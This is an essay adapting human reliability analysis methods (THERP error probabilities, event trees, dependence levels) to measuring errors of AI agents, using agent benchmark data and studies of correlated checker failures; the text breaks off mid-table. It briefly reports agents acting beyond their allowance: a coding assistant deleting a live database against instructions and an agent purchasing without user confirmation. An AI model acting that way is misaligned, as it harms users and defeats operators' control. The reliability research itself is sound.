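# Human reliability analysis methods as templates for cataloguing machine errors

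## How human error came to be treated as predictable

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the engineering practice of identifying the errors people may make in a task and estimating the probability of each. It began in nuclear weapons work and moved into nuclear power, which remains its main field, though analysts have since used it in air traffic control and the oil and car industries. Its results usually go into a probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a possible accident down into a sequence of failures, assigns each a probability and combines the probabilities. These failures include equipment faults, such as a pump that does not start, and human errors, such as a technician forgetting to reopen a valve after maintenance or an operator misreading a gauge.

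Engineers had failure rates for pumps and valves before they had any for the people who operated them, and many left the people out of their assessments, which amounted to assuming that operators never made mistakes. As late as 1980, Swain and Guttmann complained in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* that numerous safety studies either omitted human error or made unrealistic assumptions about it, and warned that both could lead to dangerous conclusions.

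### From weapons assembly to reactors

Alan Swain encountered the problem of predicting human error at Sandia Corporation, a contractor in Albuquerque that worked on nuclear weapons for the US Atomic Energy Commission. The problem was acute there because Sandia put great weight on the reliability of its weapons but did little or no field testing. Its engineers had to work out the chance of failure from the parts and from how workers had assembled them. Rigby (1967), in *The Sandia Human Error Rate Bank (SHERB)*, explained that the group chose to measure error because it was the one aspect of human performance compatible with the statistics that reliability engineers already kept. A switch's failures per thousand operations and a worker's errors per thousand opportunities are both probabilities, so they can go into the same equation.

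Swain presented the approach in November 1962 at a symposium in New York, during the annual meeting of the Human Factors Society. In *Human Error Quantification*, the printed record of that symposium, Swain called it THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. THERP splits a task into steps and combines their error probabilities. In *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, Swain (1963) acknowledged that THERP's five stages were those of any ordinary engineering reliability study, with humans in place of hardware, and that Sandia had applied the same general procedure to a weapon system about ten years earlier.

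The method depended on accurate error rates, and the other two speakers in New York had different ways of getting them. James Altman of the American Institute for Research used laboratory data. His colleagues searched several thousand research reports for data on small actions, such as reading a scale or moving a joystick, and found something usable in 164. The error rates were far too high for real operations, apparently because experimenters had designed their tasks to produce plenty of errors, so Altman scaled them down. Field studies suggested a probability of about 0.13 that a military mission would contain at least one human error, and the relevant missions averaged 50 actions per operator, which gives roughly 0.13 / 50 = 0.0026 per action. Dividing this by the laboratory average of 0.31935 gave a factor of about 0.008, and Altman's group multiplied every laboratory error rate by it.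 Using one factor for every kind of action is a crude correction, and the group had not yet checked the results in the field.

L. W. Rook, a psychologist at Sandia, derived error rates from factory records. Weapons plants documented each unit in such detail that he could trace a defect back to the human error that caused it. He collected descriptions of 18,000 defects that people had caused, and calculated rates for about 30 of the most frequent errors in electrical assembly from more than two million opportunities for error. In every repetitive task he examined, from soldering circuit boards to cementing components together, workers left out a routine operation about five times in 100,000. The rates he measured in certain assembly tasks were within a factor of two to four of the estimates from Altman's store.

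Swain thought this rough match quite adequate for errors with probabilities between one in a thousand and one in 100,000, since designers often needed only the right order of magnitude. He had also noticed that engineers would change a design in response to a number but not to a phrase like "moderately error-likely". In his view, the work was held back because military agencies recorded how many errors people made but seldom how many chances they had to make them. Rigby gave the example of soldering, where a count of bad joints per unit means little until one knows how many joints each unit has. In 1967 Sandia's own data bank was still a small box of file cards.

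*Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) reports that Swain met Jens Rasmussen of the Risø laboratory in Denmark in 1969 to discuss whether THERP would suit nuclear power. Rasmussen is best known for dividing human performance into automatic skill, stored rules and reasoning from knowledge. The first large application was the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, with Swain and Henry Guttmann as its human reliability analysts. The study contained only summaries of their work, and readers had trouble seeing where the numbers came from, so the two set out to write a full account. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) described the project in September 1978, when they had been working on it for two years. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island made the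 subject urgent. A draft went out for public comment in October 1980, and the final *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* appeared in 1983.

Boring regards every later HRA method as either a refinement of THERP or an attempt to repair its shortcomings; a review he cites, by Bell and Holroyd, had identified 39 HRA methods by 2009. THERP's weakness was the one Swain had named in 1962, a shortage of hard data such as Rook's counts. Most of the probabilities in the 1980 draft were what Swain and Guttmann called "derived" data, which they had extrapolated from more or less similar tasks or based on their own judgement. Decades later Swain told Boring that the failure to gather harder data had disappointed him, and that he had never considered his tables final.

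### An action outside the limits

Counting errors requires a rule for what qualifies as one. Swain and Guttmann borrowed theirs from engineering and defined a human error as an "out-of-tolerance action". The system sets the tolerances, much as a drawing sets them for a machined part, and calling an action an error does not imply blame. Green, in *Understanding Human "Error"*, quotes the same definition from the 1983 text, so the definition was kept when the draft was revised.

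Under this definition, an operator who answers an alarm in 2.3 seconds one day and 3.1 the next has made no error if the plant can tolerate either time. Spilling coffee on the control-room floor is an error, because the cup could as easily have tipped over the control panel. Swain and Guttmann call this a no-cost error and want people to act on it before the same slip does damage. A person who misunderstands an order and confidently carries out the wrong action has also made an error, because the action is outside the limits.

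Intention matters only in deciding whom the handbook covers. It includes people who mean to do the right thing, even if they depart from a procedure because they think their own way is better, and excludes anyone who means to do harm. An analyst can apply the tolerance rule by watching what happens to the plant, but must know something about the person's purpose to apply this exclusion.

Within these limits, there are two basic types of error. An *error of omission* is leaving out a required action, such as never reopening a valve. An *error of commission* is doing the action wrongly or doing something the task did not require, such as opening the wrong valve. Swain and Guttmann class unnecessary acts, acts in the wrong order and acts at the wrong time as errors of commission, but list them separately because their causes often differ.

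Omissions are much easier to predict than commissions. An analyst can go through a written procedure and ask what would happen if someone skipped each step. But no document lists the things an operator might do unasked, and Swain and Guttmann admit that these extraneous actions are the weak point of the analysis. They can only suggest looking for the few that would do the most damage and giving them very broad ranges of probability. Critics later faulted THERP for its heavy emphasis on omissions, and several of its successors focused mainly on commissions.

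### Why the handbook looks at the work first

There is a practical reason for the refusal to blame. Swain and Guttmann separate *situation-caused errors*, whose main causes lie in the design of the work, from *human-caused errors*, whose main causes lie in some characteristic of the person. If maintenance staff do not follow a written procedure step by step, an investigator who puts this down to carelessness has nothing to repair. Swain and Guttmann report that asking why the staff did not use the procedure will nearly always show that its layout and wording made it inconvenient. But if one man persistently ignores a well-written procedure that all his colleagues use, the error is human-caused, and his manager can fairly tell him that his job depends on using it.

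The handbook holds that most errors in well-defined work are situation-caused. One reason is that people who make an unusual number of errors of their own do not keep control-room jobs for long. The remaining staff are trained and reasonably dependable, so the errors they still make are likely to come from their work situation. Swain and Guttmann also point to the history of "accident proneness". Early in the twentieth century, investigators labelled certain industrial workers accident-prone, but later analysts found that some of these workers had had no more accidents than chance would explain. In any large workforce, a few people will have several accidents by bad luck alone.

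This argument is reasonable, but it relies on what ergonomists have long recognised and gives no count of errors by cause. The paper's own examples also show how easily the two types overlap. When an operator sits on the edge of a control panel and shuts down the reactor, the paper calls the error situation-caused, because a designer should have foreseen it, and also human-caused, because operators know better than to sit there. The distinction works best as advice about where to look first, since a better label helps everyone who uses the panel, while a reprimand reaches one person.

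Safety researchers have since argued over the term "human error". Boring notes that many now regard it as pejorative, whatever Swain intended. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* reviews 60 years of theory and method and records doubts about whether an approach built on error is a good way to understand accidents. The engineering definition is still the one that allows analysts to assign a probability to an error.

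### Variable people, steady rates

Swain and Guttmann insist that nobody ever does anything exactly the same way twice, and that an operator's behaviour can change remarkably from one moment to the next. Yet they also hold that an analyst can predict, within bounds, how reliably a trained person will perform a task.

The number of errors over a long run of acts can be predicted even though nobody can say which acts will go wrong. Suppose an error has a probability of one in a thousand and people have 100,000 independent opportunities to make it. The expected number of errors is 100 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the count will usually fall between 80 and 120. Rook's factory data showed a similar pattern, with omissions occurring at a rate of about five in 100,000 across quite different tasks, while individual workers varied widely.

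Variability also causes many errors. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone who measures the same length of pipe many times. The results scatter around an average, and the probability of what they call a random error is the share of results that fall outside the tolerance. It rises if the person becomes less consistent or the tolerance becomes stricter. A miscalibrated ruler shifts all the results to one side and produces systematic errors, even if the worker is very consistent. Skilled operators mostly make a third kind, sporadic errors, which are like a good marksman's occasional wild shot. For example, a technician takes a phone call in the middle of a job and resumes at the wrong step. Telling him to be more careful achieves little, so Swain and Guttmann recommend collecting such cases from large numbers of operators and looking for conditions the cases share.

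A typical entry gives an error probability of 0.01 with a tenfold range, from 0.002 to 0.02, and an estimated 10% or so chance that the real figure lies outside it. The range covers differences between people and between conditions, as well as uncertainty in the estimate itself. It assumes that the person has adequate training for the task.

### When the operator is an AI system

Suppose a company wants to delete old test records from a database. An administrator used to do this, but now the company gives the job to a *language-model agent*, a language model that takes actions over many steps through tools such as a browser or a code environment. The agent is supposed to work on a copy of the database, but the copy and the live version have nearly identical names and share a password. The agent connects to the live version and deletes several thousand customer records. This agent is an *AI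 operator*, an AI system that carries out a task a human operator would otherwise perform.

Much of Swain's vocabulary fits this case. The deletion was an error because it fell outside the limits that the company's system could tolerate, whatever went on inside the model. It was an error of commission; if the agent had also skipped a required backup, that would have been an error of omission. The two database names were easy to confuse in the same way as neighbouring switches with similar labels, which are one of the handbook's examples of a situation-caused error.

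Other parts of the method are harder to carry over to machines. The argument that situations cause most errors depended on the assumption that employers weed out unreliable staff one at a time, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weakness. The numbers in the handbook come from people, or from psychologists' judgements about people, and a language model may not skip a step as often as a technician does, or for the same reasons. Anyone borrowing these methods for machines first needs to separate the parts that describe tasks, which hold for whatever performs them, from the parts that describe people.

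## How THERP turns a task into an error probability

In THERP, the analyst first works out what someone has to do and how it could go wrong, and only then looks up how often people make each error. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) sets out the method step by step as a companion to the final handbook. Its main example is a hypothetical plant whose operators must respond to a small leak of reactor coolant.

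### Breaking the task down

The engineers who model the plant first mark the emergency procedure steps that affect critical equipment. The human reliability analyst then visits the plant and goes through these steps with an operator, asking questions until the analyst could almost carry them out unaided.

These conversations reveal details missing from the written procedure. At Bell and Swain's plant, to "verify" that a valve is open means to check it and open it if it is shut. One step requires the operators to cool the plant down by following a second procedure. The operator in the example knows this procedure so well that he would not look it up, so Bell and Swain allow for the possibility that he forgets the whole of it.

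The analyst next divides each task into individual actions and lists them in a table, with the equipment, its location, the signals that show whether the action has worked, and the errors an operator might make. The plant's layout largely determines which errors the analyst lists. In one step, the operator uses four valve switches, which are separated from the rest of the panel by coloured tape. He is unlikely to choose the wrong group, but a similar switch sits right beside the fourth, so he might skip the first switch and operate the other three and the similar one. In the ventilation room, the four switches he needs are among dozens that look alike. Bell and Swain list a possible selection error for each of the four, but none for a valve that stands alone in a stairwell.

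They also warn against dropping an error because it seems unlikely. Most error probabilities in nuclear plant work are around one in a thousand, and an error that rare can still add substantially to the probability that a safety system fails.

### The tables and the event tree

Swain and Guttmann calculate a human error probability (HEP) by dividing the number of times people made a particular error by the number of chances they had to make it. The handbook's tables contain *nominal HEPs*, which apply to a kind of task before the analyst considers local conditions.

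In the 1983 handbook, someone who works through a list of up to ten items and ticks off each one has a 0.001 probability of leaving out any given item. The probability rises to 0.003 for a longer list, to 0.01 for a long list with no boxes to tick, and to 0.05 if the person should be using the written procedure but is not. An operator choosing among similar controls has a 0.003 probability of picking the wrong one if only labels distinguish them, and 0.001 if the panel arranges them in clearly marked functional groups. The probability of misreading a digital display is 0.001, and of misreading a graph 0.01.

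Unless a table states otherwise, these figures assume a plant in normal operation, a reasonably comfortable control room, and qualified staff with at least six months in the job and no unusual stress. Each figure also has an uncertainty range. For most of the entries above, the analyst finds the range by dividing and multiplying the figure by three, so 0.003 has a range of 0.001 to 0.009.

The event tree combines the probabilities for each action. It starts at the top with the first action and splits into two branches, the left for doing the action correctly and the right for making the error. Each later action splits in the same way, in the order the operator performs them. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path.

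Suppose an operator has to select a switch that only its label distinguishes from its neighbours, read a digital display, and read a value off a graph. The HEPs are 0.003, 0.001 and 0.01. Assume that the three actions are independent, so that success or failure on one does not change the probability of error on the next. If any single error makes the task fail, the tree has four end points:

| Path through the tree | Calculation | Probability |
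|---|---|---|
| Wrong switch | 0.003 | 0.003000 |
| Right switch, display misread | 0.997 × 0.001 | 0.000997 |
| Right switch, display read correctly, graph misread | 0.997 × 0.999 × 0.01 | 0.009960 |
| No error | 0.997 × 0.999 × 0.99 | 0.986043 |

The first three rows add up to 0.013957, so the probability of at least one error is about 0.014, or one in 72. With probabilities this small, adding the three HEPs gives almost the same answer. Misreading the graph accounts for more than two-thirds of the total, and replacing the graph with a second digital display would reduce the total to about 0.005.

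If the plant fails only when several errors occur together, the analyst must multiply their probabilities, and wrongly assuming the errors are independent can make the result far too low. A full analysis therefore adjusts the HEPs for dependence between actions, as well as for local conditions. The last adjustment is for recovery, the detection and correction of an error before it has consequences. Bell and Swain leave this step until last to save work, because the analyst can first drop any error that would hardly affect the plant even if nobody corrected it.

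### Where the numbers came from

Swain and Guttmann called most of the probabilities in their 1980 draft "derived", and Bell and Swain wrote three years later that most of the handbook's estimates were still extrapolations from work outside nuclear plants. They justified the extrapolations by arguing that two jobs can require the same behaviour even if the equipment differs. Reading a gauge in a chemical works, for example, is much like reading one in a reactor control room. The 1980 draft drew on power plants, training simulators, the process industries, military and industrial records, field studies, laboratory experiments and expert opinion.

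The uncertainty ranges were also based on judgement, and Bell and Swain point out that they are not statistical confidence limits. Most of the tabulated figures concern actions that follow a rule. Relatively little information was available about errors of interpretation or decision, although these can strongly affect the course of an accident.

Swain and Guttmann considered their figures good enough for comparing designs and procedures within one plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. The worked example supports this modest claim, because a designer needs to know that the graph is the weak spot and would make the same change whether the total was 0.014 or 0.03. Some later methods use far fewer numbers. Kelly and Boring (2009) teach one called SPAR-H in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It gives every diagnosis a starting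 error probability of 0.01 and every action one of 0.001, which the analyst then adjusts for conditions.

### Measuring the errors of an AI operator

Much of this extrapolation is unnecessary for an AI operator, because its owner can give it the same task thousands of times. The company in the database example could restore its test system after each attempt, restart the agent and count how often it connects to the wrong database. Nobody can put a reactor crew through the same accident that many times, and the crew would learn from each attempt, unlike an agent that keeps no memory between runs.

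METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, has published collections of such runs. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, counts 41,629 runs on 170 tasks in one release and 24,008 runs on 228 tasks in another. The two sets of runs overlap slightly.

Rare errors still take many runs to measure. If an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without making a particular error, its owner can be 95% confident only that the error's probability is below about 0.001, which is no lower than the handbook's figure for misreading a digital display. The measurement also applies only to the model, tools and instructions tested.

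Small error rates matter because many agent tasks take hundreds of steps. If each step fails independently with a probability of 0.001, and any failure ruins the task, the probability of completing *n* steps is 0.999 to the power *n*. This is about 90% for 100 steps, 50% for 693 steps and 37% for 1,000. To have a 99% chance of completing 693 steps, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 69,000 per step.

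### A half-life for agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies similar reasoning to METR's data. Kwa and colleagues at METR had collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and recorded how long people took to complete them. For each AI model, they estimated the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

Ord proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*: if it has not failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute is always the same. The minutes are those that a human would need for the work, whatever the agent's own running time. Success then declines exponentially with the length of the task, and the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, T₅₀, is its half-life:

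probability of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. It can reach 80% only on tasks of up to about 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated task lengths of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer is 0.25, compared with 0.32 in Ord's model, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

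The model would hold if a task were a chain of subtasks and the agent had to get every one right. The length of the subtasks does not matter, since the probability of completing one 60-minute task is the same as that of completing six 10-minute tasks in a row. This is much like a THERP event tree without recovery, and Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents at the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where the model predicts about 6%.

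In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*, that sets how the hazard rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is lower and rises if it is higher. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people, which suggested both became less likely to fail the further they got.

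The choice of curve greatly changes the estimated task length at high levels of reliability. For 99% success, the Weibull curve gives a task length one-twentieth of that given by METR's curve, yet both fit the data about equally well. Ord concluded that nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

Zhao has since shown that one cannot tell from such curves how the hazard rate changes within a task. Each task in the data has only one length, so the curve mixes the effect of length with differences in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard rate of 0.1 per minute and the other half a rate of 0.001. For tasks of 10 minutes, the average success rate is 68%. At 20 minutes it is 56%, rather than the 46% that a single constant rate would give, because the extra time barely affects the easy tasks. The hazard rate appears to fall even though it is constant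 in every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Repeated runs can help separate the two effects. If the hazard rate is constant, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task with the same rate. Two successes at the shorter task are more likely than one success at the longer task if the rate rises during a task, and less likely if it falls.

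Zhao applied a test of this kind to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in the first release, the results pointed to a rising rate, but in the second release they depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes, among other things, that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and Zhao acknowledges that the data cannot confirm these assumptions. Even a rising rate could arise either because errors compound during a task or because the difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

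The constant rate is therefore still a reasonable rule of thumb for tasks near an agent's half-life. Anyone who needs a figure for 99% reliability will have to measure it on the task itself.

### What an average success rate hides

An error probability of 0.5 can describe an agent that always completes half of its tasks and always fails the other half, or one that has an even chance on every attempt at every task. Retrying a failed task would often work with the second agent but never with the first. However, the first agent's owner could find out which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those, while the second agent could not be relied on for any task.

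The first pattern is common in METR's data. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning the model succeeded every time or failed every time. They would have expected about 60% if the runs had been independent.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this property directly. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. Each model attempted each task five times, and the researchers calculated twelve measures of its consistency between runs, its robustness to changed conditions, the predictability of its failures and its safety.

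Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The average over all tasks would be 1 for the first agent described above. It should be 0 for the second, but with only five runs per task, chance would raise its expected score to 0.2, so the measure is fairly coarse.

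Reliability improved less than accuracy over the two years of releases. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. All the models still produced inconsistent outcomes, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the data format, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Recent models estimated their chances of success more accurately, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

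Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers used a single software framework for each. The overall score also gives equal weight to qualities that may differ greatly in importance in a real job. Still, the finding about consistency does not depend on how they combined the scores.

The airline benchmark also shows how much an error count depends on the limits that define an error. Earlier researchers had found faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues based their results on the other 26. An agent that handles a request properly but is marked as failing has made no error in Swain's sense.

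### What counts as a step

Dividing errors by opportunities requires counting the opportunities, and an agent's work has no obvious unit. Bell and Swain define a task as an amount of activity that the operator sees as a unit. In their coolant leak example, an operator has to open or check ten valves on one level of the plant. He thinks of this as a single job and will either remember or forget all of it, so Bell and Swain count one opportunity for omission instead of ten.

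An analyst can ask an operator how he sees his work, but the log of an agent's run contains commands and text, which can be divided in many ways. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks, and a typical run has 20 commands and 10,000 tokens (the pieces of words a language model produces one at a time). Its error rate is about 0.005 per command or 0.00001 per token. Both figures are correct, but neither is comparable with the handbook's 0.003 for choosing the wrong control.

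An agent's sequence of steps also changes from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and that their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. An event tree based on one run may therefore not fit the next. Ord avoided this problem by using human minutes as his unit, but that works only to the extent that human time indicates how difficult a task is for an agent.

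A more practical solution is to count the requirements of the task, which are the same however the agent does it. In the database example, the agent must connect to the right database, make a backup and select only the old test records, so each run has three opportunities for error. The company can measure the error rate for each requirement over repeated runs and combine the rates in an event tree, provided it checks whether the errors tend to occur together. Reactor analysts similarly start with the equipment that has to work.

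### Actions that nobody asked for

Counting a task's requirements leaves out anything else an agent does. Swain and Guttmann had admitted that these extraneous acts were the weak point of their method, and Bell and Swain seldom considered them. An analyst who followed Bell and Swain's guide would note that an operator might choose the wrong switch, but would not usually predict which one or how that would affect the plant.

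Researchers were still working on this problem twelve years after the final handbook. *Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis* (Barriere, Wreathall and colleagues, 1995) applied a new approach to errors of commission. Kelly and Boring advise analysts to look for conditions that make these errors more likely, chiefly missing, misleading or ambiguous information.

The gap is more serious for agents. A control room has a fixed number of switches, and its operators have trained on a set of procedures. An agent with a command line and the company's passwords can take a far wider range of actions and makes its own plan. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An analyst who went through the required steps of either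 job and asked how each might go wrong could easily have missed these actions.

Since nobody can list every unwanted action, Rabanser and colleagues listed unwanted results. Their four rules for the airline tasks required the agent to make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the correct amounts, verify the customer's identity and not let anyone get around company policy. A language model then checked the full record of each run for violations. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

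This makes extraneous acts countable, with each run as one opportunity. But it misses any harm the rules do not cover, and the language model that judges the runs can make mistakes. The sample is also small for rare events. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks give 130 runs, and a serious violation that never occurred in 130 independent runs could still have a true rate of about 2%.

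## Dependence between errors, and checks that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities of two errors gives the probability of making both only if making one does not change the chance of making the other. In some control rooms, operators turn a pair of valve switches together, one with each hand. Suppose the probability of forgetting each switch is 0.01. Multiplying gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for forgetting both. But an operator who forgets one will almost certainly forget the other, so the true probability is close to 0.01, nearly a hundred times higher.

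*Dependence* is the degree to which failure on one step or check changes the probability of failure on the next. It can be negative, as when someone who has just made a mistake takes extra care. Swain and Guttmann thought negative dependence was rare in nuclear plants and modelled only positive dependence, where one failure makes another more likely.

### Five levels

The best way to find the strength of a link is to count how often people fail the second task after failing the first and after succeeding at it. Swain and Guttmann seldom had such counts, so they devised a model with five levels of dependence. In the formulas below, *N* is the probability of failing the second task when nothing else affects it. The last column assumes that the first task also has an error probability of 0.01.

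| Dependence | Probability of failing the second task after failing the first | Value if *N* = 0.01 | Probability of failing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Low dependence raises the error probability from *N* by 5% of the distance to 1, moderate dependence by about 15% and high dependence by half. If *N* is small, its exact value hardly affects the result. Under high dependence, a checker with an error probability of 0.01 and one with 0.0001 both miss about half of the errors that reach them, so making the checker more careful hardly helps unless it also weakens the dependence.

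Swain and Guttmann chose these percentages because the values gave believable answers for nuclear plants; they did not derive them from data, and they called them interim. They had first tried evenly spaced levels of roughly 25%, 50% and 75%, but even low dependence then made a double failure about 25 times as likely as under independence, so they used smaller steps.

The effect grows with the number of tasks. In one of their examples, three tasks have error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. If the tasks are independent, the probability of failing all three is 0.000000015. With low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two, it is about 0.000027, nearly 1,800 times higher.

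Dependence between errors raises the probability of system failure when the system fails only if every task goes wrong. If a single error is enough to cause failure, dependence lowers the probability slightly, because errors tend to occur together instead of being spread across separate attempts.

### Adding a second checker

Plants often have one person check another's work, which Swain and Guttmann call *human redundancy*. It is a form of recovery, and it adds a fork to the event tree after the error, where the checker either catches it or misses it.

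One example is a technician who tests a back-up diesel generator every Monday and has a 0.01 probability of forgetting to put it back online. An inspector checks it immediately afterwards and has a 0.1 probability of missing the error. The probability that the generator stays offline after both steps is therefore 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. A second check four days later, with a 0.05 probability of missing the error, reduces the share of time for which the generator is unavailable from 0.001 to about 0.0006. The probability used for each check must be the probability that the checker fails *given that the error has happened*, which is how the calculation accounts for dependence.

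People can also recover from their own errors when the results look strange. Suppose a technician sets up his test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. All three will seem to need adjusting. Swain and Guttmann judged that he would adjust the first without question, but that nine times in ten he would become suspicious at the second and recheck his equipment. Otherwise, he would adjust the third as well. If the probability of the original mistake is 0.01, the probability of miscalibrating all three is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. They expected him to notice large discrepancies much sooner and miss only one in a thousand. None of the five levels fitted this case, and they estimated the probabilities directly.

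### How analysts choose a level

The handbook gives guidelines for choosing a level but no fixed rules. Dependence is stronger between actions that are close together in time or space, between actions that the operator thinks of as one job, and between colleagues with similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst who is unsure which of two levels to choose should take the higher one.

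Swain and Guttmann illustrate the choice of dependence level with a man checking his own tax return. If he adds up a column again in the same direction, dependence is high, because he is likely to repeat any slip. Dependence is low if he adds from the bottom up instead, though he may still misread a badly written 3 as an 8 both times. If he waits a day and starts afresh, his arithmetic is practically independent of the first attempt. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again, and dependence remains high or complete however long he waits.

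Analysts still disagree about how often to apply these adjustments. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H*, a guide to a simpler method, assumes that they should not be needed often. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, set out a newer approach for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst looks for five relationships between two failures: the same system or function, the same location, the same personnel, closeness in time, and shared procedures. If any apply, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action, for instance by leaving less time or misleading the crew about the state of the plant. The analyst then recalculates the probability of the second failure under those conditions. This takes more work than picking one of five levels, but it gives a reason for each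 increase in probability.

### Earlier errors in the same run

A language model produces each new step from its *context*, the text it takes as input, which usually includes its own earlier output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors in that text lead to further errors. The researchers gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers judged each addition separately, so adding correctly to a wrong total did not count as a new error.

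All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. This could have been because the text was getting longer or because it contained more errors. To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

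The models became less accurate as the history contained more wrong answers, whereas the technician with the faulty test equipment would have grown suspicious after a series of errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it arises because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake.

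Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded them for completing tasks. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they approached each turn afresh. For models that did not reason first, deleting the history reduced self-conditioning, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

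The task was artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including web shopping. A later experiment suggests that the weak point depends on what the model has to keep track of. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same range of Qwen3 models but had them keep a written counter that went up by one at each step. The counter stayed accurate in runs where the running total would have failed, since adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it. But inserting blocks of extra text into the context damaged the counter far more than it damaged the work within each step.

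The handbook's rule about closeness in time therefore needs changing for an agent. Waiting a day makes no difference if the earlier error is still in the context, and starting with a clean context removes the error at once. Whether an error left in the context does any harm depends on the model. Even in a model that shows no self-conditioning, one error can lead to another more directly, for example if the model saved a wrong figure to a file and later relies on it.

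### Two copies of one model

Suppose the company with the test database has a second copy of its agent review each plan before the first copy acts. The reviewer starts with a clean context, like the taxpayer who returns to his form the next day, so it is unlikely to repeat a chance slip. But it has the same training, so if the first copy was misled by the two database names, the reviewer may well be too.

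*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often pairs of agents fail together. The agents did retail and financial jobs, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. The first agent passed its work to the second, and code rather than a language model checked whether each had met its requirements. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model, a smaller Mistral model, or Google's Gemma 3 12B, with 6,000 jobs for each combination.

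The percentages below are calculated from their counts. The high-dependence column uses the handbook's formula, with the second agent's overall failure rate as *N*.

| Second agent | Its overall failure rate | Its failure rate when the first agent failed | Rate under high dependence | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37% | 92% | 69% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
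| Smaller model, same company | 51% | 97% | 75% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different company | 37% | 87% | 68% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

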